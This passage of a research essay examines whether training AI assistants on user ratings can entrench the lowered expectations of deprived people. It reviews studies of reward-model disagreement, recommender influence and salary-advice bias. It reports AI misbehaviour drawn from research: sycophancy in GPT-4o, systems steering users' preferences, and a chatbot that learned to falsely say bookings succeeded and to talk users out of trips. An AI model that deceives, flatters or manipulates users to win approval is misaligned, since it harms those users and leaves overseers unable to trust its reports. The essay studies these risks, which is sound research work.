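Developers could try to detect the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. One version of the model could explain 53% of the variation in scores from the answers alone. When they trained it on each kind of rating separately, it explained 89% and 77%, so the lower figure on the mixed data is a sign of hidden context. In the wage example, a wide range of scores for x could prompt the charity to check who was rejecting it. But this method would find no disagreement if every rater had adapted.

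The researchers also used these ranges to build a cautious reward model, which judged each answer by the low end of its range. It preferred a harmful answer to a safe one for 13% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. But this caution could hurt the workers. If raters disagreed more about wage claims than about budgeting tips, that disagreement would count against x.

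Shirali and colleagues show that a little information about the raters, such as which pairs of judgments came from the same person, can bring the result closer to average utility. A different voting rule might also help, but by Arrow's theorem, cited in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), no way of combining rankings of three or more options meets a natural set of fairness and rationality conditions.

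Better pooling would mainly help the workers who still want to claim their wages. In the original example, the average difference is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, so a perfect average would still rank y above x. If the charity trained a separate reward model for each group, the 30% would get x and the other 70% would get y, which is what each group asked for.

### When standards have fallen

A thumbs-up works differently because the worker judges a single answer. Suppose people give a thumbs-up whenever an answer's quality is higher than their standard, and that y has a quality of 1.5. Deprived workers, whose standard is 1, approve of y, but better-off users of the same assistant, whose standard is 3, do not. Someone comparing approval rates would conclude that the assistant serves deprived workers perfectly, and might put all further effort into pleasing the better-off users.

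Now suppose x has a quality of 4 when the worker can follow it, but one time in five she gets lost in the procedure and its quality is only 0.5. Its average quality is 3.3, more than twice that of y, but deprived workers approve of x 80% of the time and of y every time. An assistant trained on their thumbs-ups would learn to give them y, because a thumbs-up doesn't record how far an answer exceeds the standard.

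Everyone still ranks a clear explanation of how to recover the wages above budgeting tips, and budgeting tips above a confusing explanation. If the charity pooled feedback from all its users, y would get more approval than x only if more than 80% of them were deprived, since better-off users never approve of y. Personalisation would make things worse for the deprived workers, because an assistant that learned separately from each group would give them y and give the better-off users x.

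Pairwise choices avoid this problem. Suppose a worker with standard s scores each answer by how far its quality q exceeds that standard. The difference that determines her choice is then:

r(x) − r(y) = (q(x) − s) − (q(y) − s) = q(x) − q(y)

The standard cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If x is clear, the difference is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 for everyone, so deprived workers and better-off users both pick x about 92% of the time. A change in standards like Ana's, which moves every score equally, therefore does not affect pairwise data.

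The cancellation fails if deprivation also makes people less sensitive to differences. Suppose a worker has come to feel that anything above her standard is about equally good, so the gap of 2.5 shrinks to 0.25. She would pick x only about 56% of the time, and her choices would influence the pooled result much less than those of someone who felt strongly.

Lower standards can therefore do harm when the charity learns from workers approving each answer separately, and they would approve many mediocre ones. The charity could avoid this by asking workers to compare answers, provided someone shows them x. It could also record how much of their unpaid wages the workers recovered, which would be external evidence of the answers' quality.

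### When nobody sees the better answer

If both answers on the screen are about budgeting, a worker cannot choose one about anything else. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises the general problem that people's behaviour gives reliable information only about choices they encounter. It also warns that an AI system guided by adaptive preferences could act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

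In most preference datasets, language models write the answers that people compare, so the models' habits limit what anyone can choose. To measure how narrow these choices are, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among answers to everyday requests. Some of the answers reflected contrasting values, such as traditional versus secular, or self-expression versus "survival", which emphasises economic and physical security. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 language models, whose English answers almost all leaned towards secular and self-expression values. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four answers from a model contained no traditional answer, or no survival answer.

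Zhang and colleagues found that several standard training methods could not learn the missing preferences from the usual kind of data, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Their study concerns cultural values, not deprivation, but the same problem would arise with any answer that models rarely write.

Training can also make a rare answer rarer. Suppose the charity's assistant comes to give x only once in a thousand answers. If the charity then uses it to write the next 10,000 pairs for workers to compare, only about 20 pairs will set x against y. This can happen even if the workers have not adapted.

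One remedy is to deliberately vary the candidate answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction did not name any of these values. Such an instruction might still miss wage claims, because raising them depends more on knowing the law than on values, so the charity might do better to have a lawyer write x. Workers would then see it, though those who had adapted might still turn it down.

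### When the system changes what people want

In all of these cases, the workers' preferences stay the same during training and use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It starts from the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which a system repeatedly takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. It adds the person's cognitive state, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates what the system does. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's state.

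The same action can then get different rewards from the same person at different times, so it is unclear what maximising the total reward means. An initial-reward objective uses the person's state at the start to determine the reward for every step, while a real-time objective uses their state at each step.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them to him turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his original state. His rewards are:

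| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob begins in his original state and the system uses the real-time objective. Doing nothing scores 10 at every step. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step, when he still hates them, and 100 at every later step. Over two steps, doing nothing totals 20 and showing conspiracy theories totals 0. Over three steps the totals are 30 and 100, and over ten they are 100 and 800. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. This can happen without any intention to manipulate him, because training favours whatever has the higher total.

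Under the initial-reward objective, the system leaves Bob alone if he starts in his original state. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later gave them up by chance, the system would draw him back in against his new wishes. This is lock-in, where a system optimised for a person's earlier preferences hinders later changes to them.

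Deprived people are at risk because they may have adapted long before they met any AI system. A resigned worker might hear that a colleague has won her claim and begin to want her own wages back. A reward model fitted a year earlier would still give y the higher reward. If the charity had also trained its assistant to plan over many conversations, the assistant might score higher by persuading her to drop the idea. Carroll and colleagues point out that even regular retraining may not be enough, because people already locked into a preference may express it again.

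The real-time objective would protect this worker if she changed her mind, but it also rewards making people easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. By the end she eats badly and is content. The charity's assistant might likewise get better ratings by reassuring workers that their pay is normal than by guiding them through a slow claim that might fail. If the ratings were thumbs-ups, the assistant could raise them just by lowering the workers' standards.

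Carroll and colleagues consider a simple case in which a person has two possible states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the average reward per step is higher afterward than the system could ever achieve without it. In the wage example, this would apply if contented workers gave higher ratings in the long run than workers still trying to get their money.

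To entrench deprivation this way, a system must interact with the same person repeatedly, be able to affect what she wants, and get credit in training for her later satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time objective. They compare the initial-reward objective to one possible way of training chatbots, in which developers fit a reward model once and then optimise long conversations against it. A chatbot trained only on separate answers has less opportunity to change people gradually.

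Planning over a shorter period removes some harmful incentives. Bob's system would leave him alone if it planned only two steps ahead. But a recommender that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user distrust later recommendations. One that planned further ahead would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can lead to undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful.

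Even if Bob gains 100 at every step, the system may not have done him a favour. Carroll and colleagues argue that calling it a favour assumes we can add up rewards over time and compare those of his earlier and later selves. The original Bob might want his objection to count for more in a longer plan, so that no amount of later enjoyment could outweigh it. But the later Bob could then inflate his enthusiasm in response, and the two would never arrive at stable numbers.

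The objection is more persuasive in another of their examples, which has the same rewards. An AI personal trainer nudges Diana to exercise when she is tired and wants to be left alone. Once she has more energy, she is glad of them. Many people would approve of this and disapprove of what happened to Bob, so we cannot tell from the rewards alone which kind of influence is acceptable. An assistant that encouraged a resigned worker to claim her wages would also be changing her preferences.

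### Simulated recommenders

Carroll and colleagues invented their numbers to show that these failures are possible. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) uses effects known from psychology to simulate how users' preferences might change over many recommendations from a recommender system. The simulations represent each user's tastes and each item as lists of numbers. The better the two lists match, the higher the user rates the item.

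One of the effects is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Each time the system shows an item, the user's tastes move a fixed fraction of the way towards it. When the system always recommended the item with the highest predicted rating, the user's tastes converged on an item that the system kept recommending. If something similar happened with the charity's assistant, workers who saw only budgeting tips would come to prefer them, even if they had not adapted beforehand.

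Another effect is hedonic adaptation, in which people's satisfaction returns to its usual level some time after a change for better or worse. Curmei and colleagues model this as a steady pull towards a fixed baseline. When they simulated it alone, users returned to their baseline whatever the system showed them. When they combined it with mere exposure, recommendations still moved people's tastes, but the pull limited how far. By their equations, if each exposure moves someone a tenth of the way towards an item and the baseline pulls them a hundredth of the way back, showing the same item indefinitely will leave them about 91% of the way from their baseline to that item.

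Hedonic adaptation works against entrenchment in these simulations because the baseline never changes. If years of low pay had lowered a worker's baseline, adaptation would return her to low expectations after every improvement, but the simulations do not model this.

A third effect is closer to a changing standard. Curmei and colleagues based it on operant conditioning, in which people do more of what brings them rewards. Their simulated users expect each item to match the average of their past ratings, and like it more if it is better than that and less if it is worse. After a run of disappointing items, expectations fall until even an ordinary item exceeds them. In the simulations, this made users swing between enthusiasm and boredom. The researchers found no evidence of such swings in the psychological literature they reviewed, so the model may be wrong.

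They also built a recommender that deliberately steered users with mere exposure, by offering only items in the direction their tastes were already moving. It achieved higher ratings and more variety than a standard recommender. An operator who checked only these two measures would think it was the better system and not notice that it was manipulating users' tastes.

Curmei and colleagues did not test their models on data from a deployed recommender. The experiments they cite as most relevant to hedonic adaptation lasted between a few seconds and a few days. In one, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 within a minute. Such short experiments are weak evidence about how years of poverty change someone's expectations.

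Users may be able to resist being steered. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulated people whose opinions shifted when they clicked on recommendations. Those who kept clicking at the same rate moved furthest from their original opinions. Those who clicked less and less always returned to their original opinions, but they were worth the least to the platform, which benefited from clicks. A third group adjusted their clicking to keep the drift within a limit. Real users would need a reason to click less, which they would lack if they hadn't noticed their tastes changing.

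## Do deployed AI systems show this effect?

There seems to be no published study comparing how people with and without a history of deprivation rate an AI system's answers, so nobody has directly tested whether training on satisfaction entrenches deprivation in deployed systems. Researchers have tested parts of the process and found that users often approve of conversations that could harm them, and that training on approval can make a model flatter or mislead them. Several assistants also advise disadvantaged people to ask for less, but this may have little to do with anyone's approval.

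### What users approve of

In the largest study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that relatives and intelligence agencies are conspiring against them. It might declare that a partner is toxic and that the user must leave, or write romantic messages for the user to send word for word. The researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what the user later values or does.

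Researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of problem was more common on personal topics, at about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

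The researchers classified over 500,000 more conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than rated conversations overall.

Some transcripts also contained signs that a distortion had actually happened. The thumbs-up rate was still above the baseline for users who had adopted false beliefs, but well below it for users who had made judgements or taken actions against their own values. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to regret. Some users, for example, said "it wasn't me" about messages that Claude had drafted. But regret was also one of the signs they used to identify these cases, so they would probably have missed a user who acted against their values and never regretted it. The low ratings are therefore partly a product of the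 method.

Like people with adaptive preferences, the users with false beliefs gave ratings that did not reveal that something had gone wrong. But adaptation involves losing a desire rather than gaining a false belief. The researchers also deliberately set people's circumstances aside, so by their definition even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his values. If a worker whose employer illegally underpays her asked Claude how to live on her wages and gave its accurate budgeting tips a thumbs-up, the researchers' scales would probably record no problem.

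About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, which included financial emergencies, loss of housing, isolation and mental illness. Potential for distortion was more common among more vulnerable users. But the study's main results don't give approval rates for users in material hardship, so they can't show whether poorer users are easier to please.

The ratings have other limits. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and a thumbs-up applies to all of it. We also don't know how the same user would have rated a different answer, though an experiment can address this by randomly assigning people to different answers.

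In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three such experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half of the chatbots endorsed what the person had done, and the others disapproved. People who talked to an endorsing chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The other two experiments, which used written scenarios, had similar results.

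Cheng and colleagues tested whether personal traits, including demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, changed how much people preferred the endorsing answers. None had a significant effect, so the study doesn't support the idea that some groups are especially easy to please. However, all the participants were in the United States, and the article doesn't report a comparison by past deprivation.

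Sycophancy could also help some deprived people. A worker who is furious with her employer might hear that she is right to demand her wages, while one who has given up might hear that it is wise not to make trouble. Sycophancy would then reinforce existing adaptations but would not lower expectations that were still high.

### Whether training picks it up

High approval affects later models only if training rewards it. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a preference model, also called a reward model. They generated 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, such as a user asking Claude to make a moral judgement for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and another Claude model judged which of them were disempowering.

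The researchers then used best-of-N sampling. They took N of the answers to a prompt, kept the one that the preference model scored highest, and checked whether it was disempowering. If the preference model favoured disempowering answers, these would be selected more often as N increased, because the model would have more of them to choose from. For comparison, they also simulated one preference model that always chose a disempowering answer when one was available and another that always avoided them.

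With the real preference model, the share of disempowering answers did not change substantially as N increased to 32. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, in which the model learns to do whatever users approve of. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers rather than to predict thumbs-ups. Still, it did not reliably reject disempowering answers.

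The prompts were artificial, and the model that judged the answers sometimes classified near-identical ones differently. Best-of-N sampling also selects only from answers a model has already written. If none of the 32 answers to an underpaid worker mentioned her legal rights, the test could not show whether the preference model would have favoured one that did.

OpenAI had used thumbs ratings more directly a year earlier. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and found within days that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in training. The company believes that this and other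 changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company went ahead. This is the clearest case of user approval moving a deployed assistant in a direction its developer came to regret. It is weak evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI also did not report whether poorer users reacted differently.

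In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change might help users who enjoy flattery at first but later regret it, but it would not help with a preference like Ana's for the bus, because she has been giving the bus five stars for years.

An older laboratory experiment isolated the effect of ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from users simulated by other language models. In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Only 2% of these users would reward the chatbot for encouraging the harmful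 behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

Deprived users may be a minority of those who give ratings, in which case pooling everyone's ratings would limit the effect of their low standards. But an assistant could still learn to give less to anyone whose job, neighbourhood or way of writing reveals that she is easily satisfied. Williams and colleagues showed that training can produce this kind of targeting, though they did not test it with poverty or low standards.

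Another of their simulations comes closer to sour grapes. Users asked a chatbot to book something for them, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned instead to get better ratings by discouraging users from taking the trips it could not book, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

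The users in this experiment were simulated, so no real person lost the desire to travel, and the researchers designed them to approve less of the chatbot if it was honest about the failure. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour in models of up to 27 billion parameters, but these are also small by today's standards. Sharma and colleagues' later test, on a preference model much closer to those developers use, gives less reason for alarm. The older experiment is still useful because it shows that a system can learn from ratings alone to lower people's wants.

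### Advice to ask for less

If satisfaction training entrenches deprivation, we would expect assistants to advise disadvantaged people to aim lower than others in the same position. Tests of salary advice have found something like this. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent AI models 86,000 queries about job negotiations and varied whether the candidate was a man or a woman. In the larger of their two studies, the qualifications, experience and job were the same, and only the candidate's first name and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, with an average gap of $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

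When the models ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate, they also tended to put remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and company shares, relocation assistance and severance pay higher for men. The queries did not mention children or what the candidate wanted. In the smaller study, which used open-ended questions, 80% of the recommendations to ask for childcare support went to women.

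In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) included groups that are more likely to be deprived than women applying for professional jobs. They asked older models what salary a job applicant in Denver should request, describing the applicant by sex, ethnicity or migration status. The models mostly suggested lower figures for refugees than for expatriates, and often lower ones for women and people of colour. The researchers then combined the characteristics with the highest average figures into one applicant and those with the lowest into another. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the models recommended significantly more for the resulting male Asian expatriate than for the female Hispanic refugee. This pairing was chosen to be extreme, but the original groups also differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons.

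Advice about university shows a similar pattern by class. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that the universities one Mistral model recommended to "low-class" applicants scored 41% lower on reputation than those it recommended to "high-class" applicants. The lower-scoring universities were also more accessible, so some of this may have been sensible advice for people with little money. But many universities offer scholarships, which a poor applicant may never look for if they hear only about cheaper places.

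Not every test finds a bias against disadvantaged people. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) asked models to decide who should receive scarce academic resources, such as paywalled articles or unpublished data. GPT, Gemini and Claude strongly favoured people from low-income countries, while two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, favoured people from richer regions. A model might favour poorer people when sharing resources and still advise them to ask for a low salary, but the result weakens the claim that the leading models generally give poor people less.

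### A rival cause

None of these studies shows that training on satisfaction produced the advice. Before developers use any ratings, they pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Women and refugees earn less on average, and people write about their pay in forums, surveys and news stories. A model trained on such text may learn to associate both groups with lower salaries, and could then recommend those salaries even if no user had ever rated an answer.

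Born and colleagues could not determine whether the gaps they found came from pretraining, human feedback or something else. They suggest that the models may be predicting what people in each gender role would approve of and advising accordingly. Their evidence is a survey of 500 American adults, who rated how closely each of the 25 items fitted a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The models prioritized caregiver items for women and breadwinner items for men, closely matching the ratings. But the survey measured stereotypes, which a model could also learn from pretraining. It did not measure whether women were more satisfied with the advice they got.

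Pretraining explains the salary gaps somewhat better than training to please users does. Most job applicants would presumably be pleased to hear that they can ask for a lot, so a model trained only to please them should give everyone high figures. Such training would lead to lower figures for women only if women were equally satisfied with less, or disliked being told to ask for more. Models' answers do depend on who is asking. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) found that GPT-4o's median recommendation differed by $23,000 depending on whether the employee or the employer asked. That difference might come from training to please users, but it might equally reflect that employees and employers open negotiations with different numbers.

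A model could also pick up adaptive preferences from pretraining. If some women have come to expect little after years of low pay, and they write online about what they think they should earn, their lowered expectations become part of the text that the model learns to predict. In that case, removing all thumbs-up feedback from training would not eliminate the problem.

The models may instead be correctly predicting what women prefer on average. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has not said what she wants is still discriminatory, and that workplace norms and the expectation of caring for children help shape such preferences. They also cite a finding that men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms differ less when people can clearly see the long-term cost in pay. This suggests that some of the difference comes from missing information.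 If so, a woman might change her answer as soon as she saw the figures, which adaptation would not easily explain.

### A direct test

To test the claim properly, researchers would need to compare raters with different histories of deprivation and then train models on their ratings. They could reuse the wage example, in which answer x explains how to claim unpaid wages and answer y explains how to get by without them.

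The researchers would recruit two groups of people with similar incomes, jobs and education today, only one of which had spent years in poverty. Present circumstances need to match because someone who is short of money now may choose y simply to get through the week. With participants' consent, the researchers could check their histories against tax or benefit records, since someone who has adapted may not describe their past as deprived.

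A lawyer and a debt adviser would write pairs of answers like x and y, matched in length and tone, to many questions about pay, housing and benefits. Raters would give some answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose between others in pairs. Half of each group, chosen at random, would receive a fact sheet on how long wage claims take, how often they succeed and how the law protects people who make them. Separately, a random half would be told to assume that a caseworker would handle the whole claim for free and cover the rent in the meantime.

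Different patterns in the ratings would then support different explanations:

| How the deprived group differs from the other group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Approves of y more often when it appears alone, but chooses between x and y in the same way | Their standard has changed |
| Chooses y more often, but not after reading the fact sheet | They lacked information |
| Chooses y more often, but not when a caseworker would help | Their choice was constrained |
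| Chooses y more often even with the fact sheet and the caseworker | Their ranking may have changed |

The last row says "may" because people who have had bad experiences with officials might not believe in the caseworker.

The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose the comparison group chooses x 73% of the time and the deprived group 65%. If each person judged one pair, the researchers would need about 520 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 1,000 people in each of four groups (deprived and comparison raters, with and without the fact sheet) to detect whether the sheet removed the difference entirely. Having each person judge many pairs would reduce these numbers.

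The researchers would then train one copy of a pretrained model on the deprived group's ratings and a second copy on the comparison group's, and leave a third copy untrained on ratings. All three would answer the same new questions, and assessors who didn't know which copy had written an answer would record whether it explained how to claim the money. Pretraining could not explain a difference between the two trained copies, because they would share it. If all three copies gave budgeting tips equally often, pretraining would be a more likely cause than the ratings. The researchers could also add details such as the user's job to some questions, to check for the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

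Even this design could miss some adaptation. Matching the groups on present income would select for people who have escaped poverty, and they may be the ones who never stopped wanting more. The formerly deprived raters might then answer much like the others, even if people who are still poor would answer differently. Recruiting a third group who are poor now would help, but it would be harder to separate adaptation from constrained choice in their answers.

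Anthropic could try an easier version with data like Sharma and colleagues', which already include thumbs ratings and signs of material hardship. It could check whether users in hardship are more likely than others to approve of answers that are accurate but leave out a better option. This would show the effect of present hardship, not of a person's history, and it would cover only people who use Claude and rate its answers.

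Many deprived people may not be among the users who rate AI answers. *Accessible, but Not Adopted* (2026) describes low-income American students, the first in their families to attend college, who had access to AI tools but saw little use for them. One sociology student thought AI was mainly for technical careers. Another did not realise AI mattered for their own career until they saw it in job advertisements, which sounds more like missing information than a lost desire. If people like these rarely rate answers, better-off users will outweigh them in training, as in the Pell Grant example.

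## Can choices and ratings alone reveal adaptation?

Suppose the charity with the wage chatbot kept a record of every thumbs-up and pairwise choice from its users. It might predict their next choices very well and still not know whether they had adapted. This is a problem of identification, which is the question of whether anyone could tell two explanations apart, even with unlimited data of the same kind.

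A lower standard does not show up in choices, and it raises ratings just as a better outcome would. A change in ranking should be easier to detect because it alters choices, but losing hope can alter them in the same way. A worker who picks budgeting tips over a guide to claiming her wages may no longer want the money, or she may want it as much as before but have given up on getting it.

### Wants and how people act on them

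Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study how a machine could work out what people want by watching them. They treat behaviour as the product of two hidden parts. The reward, R, is a number for how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into actions, including the person's reasoning, habits, fears and mistakes. If π is the person's behaviour, then:

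p(R) = π

An observer sees only the person's behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. To prove this, they pick a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. They assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would not help.

Lena, one of the underpaid workers, seems content and does not claim her wages, even when a caseworker offers to handle everything for free. But when a colleague wins a similar claim, Lena files one too.

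One explanation is that Lena cares more about a quiet workplace than about the money. A claim would start an argument with or without a caseworker, but once her colleague has started one, Lena has nothing to lose by joining in. The other explanation is that she wanted the money more than anything else all along, but after years of refusals she now considers an option only after she has seen someone like her get it. Both explanations predict what she does in all three situations, and we could extend both to cover any other situation.

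But the two explanations call for different help. If the first is right, budgeting tips suit Lena well until her colleague wins, whereas if the second is right, she needed help with a claim from the start. The second resembles Sen's case of people who have lost the courage to desire something they still value. The first could describe an adaptive preference or a love of quiet that Lena has had since childhood.

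The theorem still applies when people are offered new options. If Lena had accepted the caseworker's offer, an observer could still have supposed that she had no interest in the money and a habit of agreeing with officials. This explanation seems far-fetched only because of what we already believe about people.

Armstrong and Mindermann also measure how badly a system could do by acting on the wrong reward. Their measure is regret, the difference between the best result possible under the person's true reward and the result the system gets. They use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would give it at least half the largest regret possible. For example, suppose the assistant can give only answer x, the guide to claiming wages, or answer y, the budgeting tips. One is worth 1 to Lena and the other −1, but the assistant cannot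 tell which is which. Choosing wrongly gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 either way, and no other method has a lower worst-case expected regret.

### Why a simple explanation may be wrong

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out, and then describe three very short explanations of anyone's behaviour. For Lena, these would be:

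- She wants nothing at all, and simply behaves as she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and always fails.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of Lena's behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Since every explanation that fits has to reproduce the same behaviour, none can be much shorter. A believable explanation will probably be longer, because it has to specify which mistakes she makes, when, and how strongly each affects her.

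Even a believable explanation has a mirror image of about the same length. We can reverse everything Lena wants, so that R becomes −R, and give her a planner that reverses it back before acting. In symbols, if −p is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A preference for simplicity therefore gives us almost no reason to think that Lena wants things rather than hates them.

These results are less secure than the first theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann say their results hold for "reasonable" languages, meaning those that can express a few basic operations briefly. Their claim that believable explanations are longer is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments, such as that philosophers and economists have long failed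 to find a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes.

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational and which wants are likely. They hope a few such assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

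That hope is reasonable for everyday cases. If Lena drops a cup, nobody thinks she wanted to break it. But people disagree about the assumptions we would need to detect adaptation. Nussbaum and Baber, for instance, drew opposite conclusions from the same description of Jayamma. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research from 1984 in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so an outsider may not share the assumptions of the people she studies.

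Preference-learning systems already rely on an assumption of this kind. The Bradley–Terry formula treats people as choosing what they value more, apart from random slips. If Lena keeps choosing budgeting tips, a reward model fitted to her choices will estimate that she values them more. The model can't represent the possibility that she wants the money but has given up on getting it, because the formula has no term for giving up. More data would only increase the model's confidence in its estimate.

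Accurate predictions would not show that the assumption was right either. *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics* (Clarke, 2016) describes Adam, who sometimes buys kitchenware compulsively, although he has no use for it and would much rather rent films. An economist could predict Adam's monthly spending quite accurately by modeling him as fonder of kitchenware than he is. Clarke thinks the economist should accept this model for predicting Adam's purchases but reject it as an account of his mind. By the same reasoning, a reward model that predicts Lena's choices is good evidence of what she will choose next but weak evidence of what she wants.

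Even perfect knowledge of what Lena wants at every moment would not tell us why her wants changed. Suppose we knew that she wanted the money two years ago and does not want it now. A friend may have helped her make peace with a loss, or her employer may have worn her down. To tell which happened, we would need to know who did what to her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the right standard for judging a system's influence may sometimes be "unidentifiable" from the formal model alone, because the same rewards described both Bob's unwelcome conspiracy theories and Diana's welcome exercise.

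### When adaptation is a statistical illusion

Psychologists have tried for decades to observe preferences changing. In the usual experiment, which dates from 1956, people rate a set of items, such as posters or holidays, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They tend to rate the one they chose higher than before and the one they rejected lower. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, an unpleasant feeling of inconsistency that people reduce by deciding they never much liked what they gave up. This is similar to the fable of the fox and the sour grapes, except that the fox went without the grapes because he couldn't reach them, not because he chose something else.

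Egan, Santos and Bloom, in *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a version of this experiment with four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys. The children chose between stickers and the monkeys between sweets of different colours. A monkey that seemed to like red, blue and green sweets equally first chose between red and blue. If it took red, it then chose between blue and green. According to Math Goes Pop's *Math in the News* (2008), monkeys rejected blue in the second choice nearly two-thirds of the time, as if turning it down once had made them like it less.

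The economist Keith Chen noticed that this could happen without any change of preference. Chen (2008), in *Rationalization and Cognitive Dissonance*, argued that researchers had treated their measurements of preferences as perfectly precise. A monkey that seems to like three colours equally may still have slight preferences among them, and there are six possible orders:

| Order, best first | Chooses red over blue? | Prefers green to blue? |
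|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, green | Yes | No |
| Red, green, blue | Yes | Yes |
| Green, red, blue | Yes | Yes |
| Blue, red, green | No | No |
| Blue, green, red | No | No |
| Green, blue, red | No | Yes |

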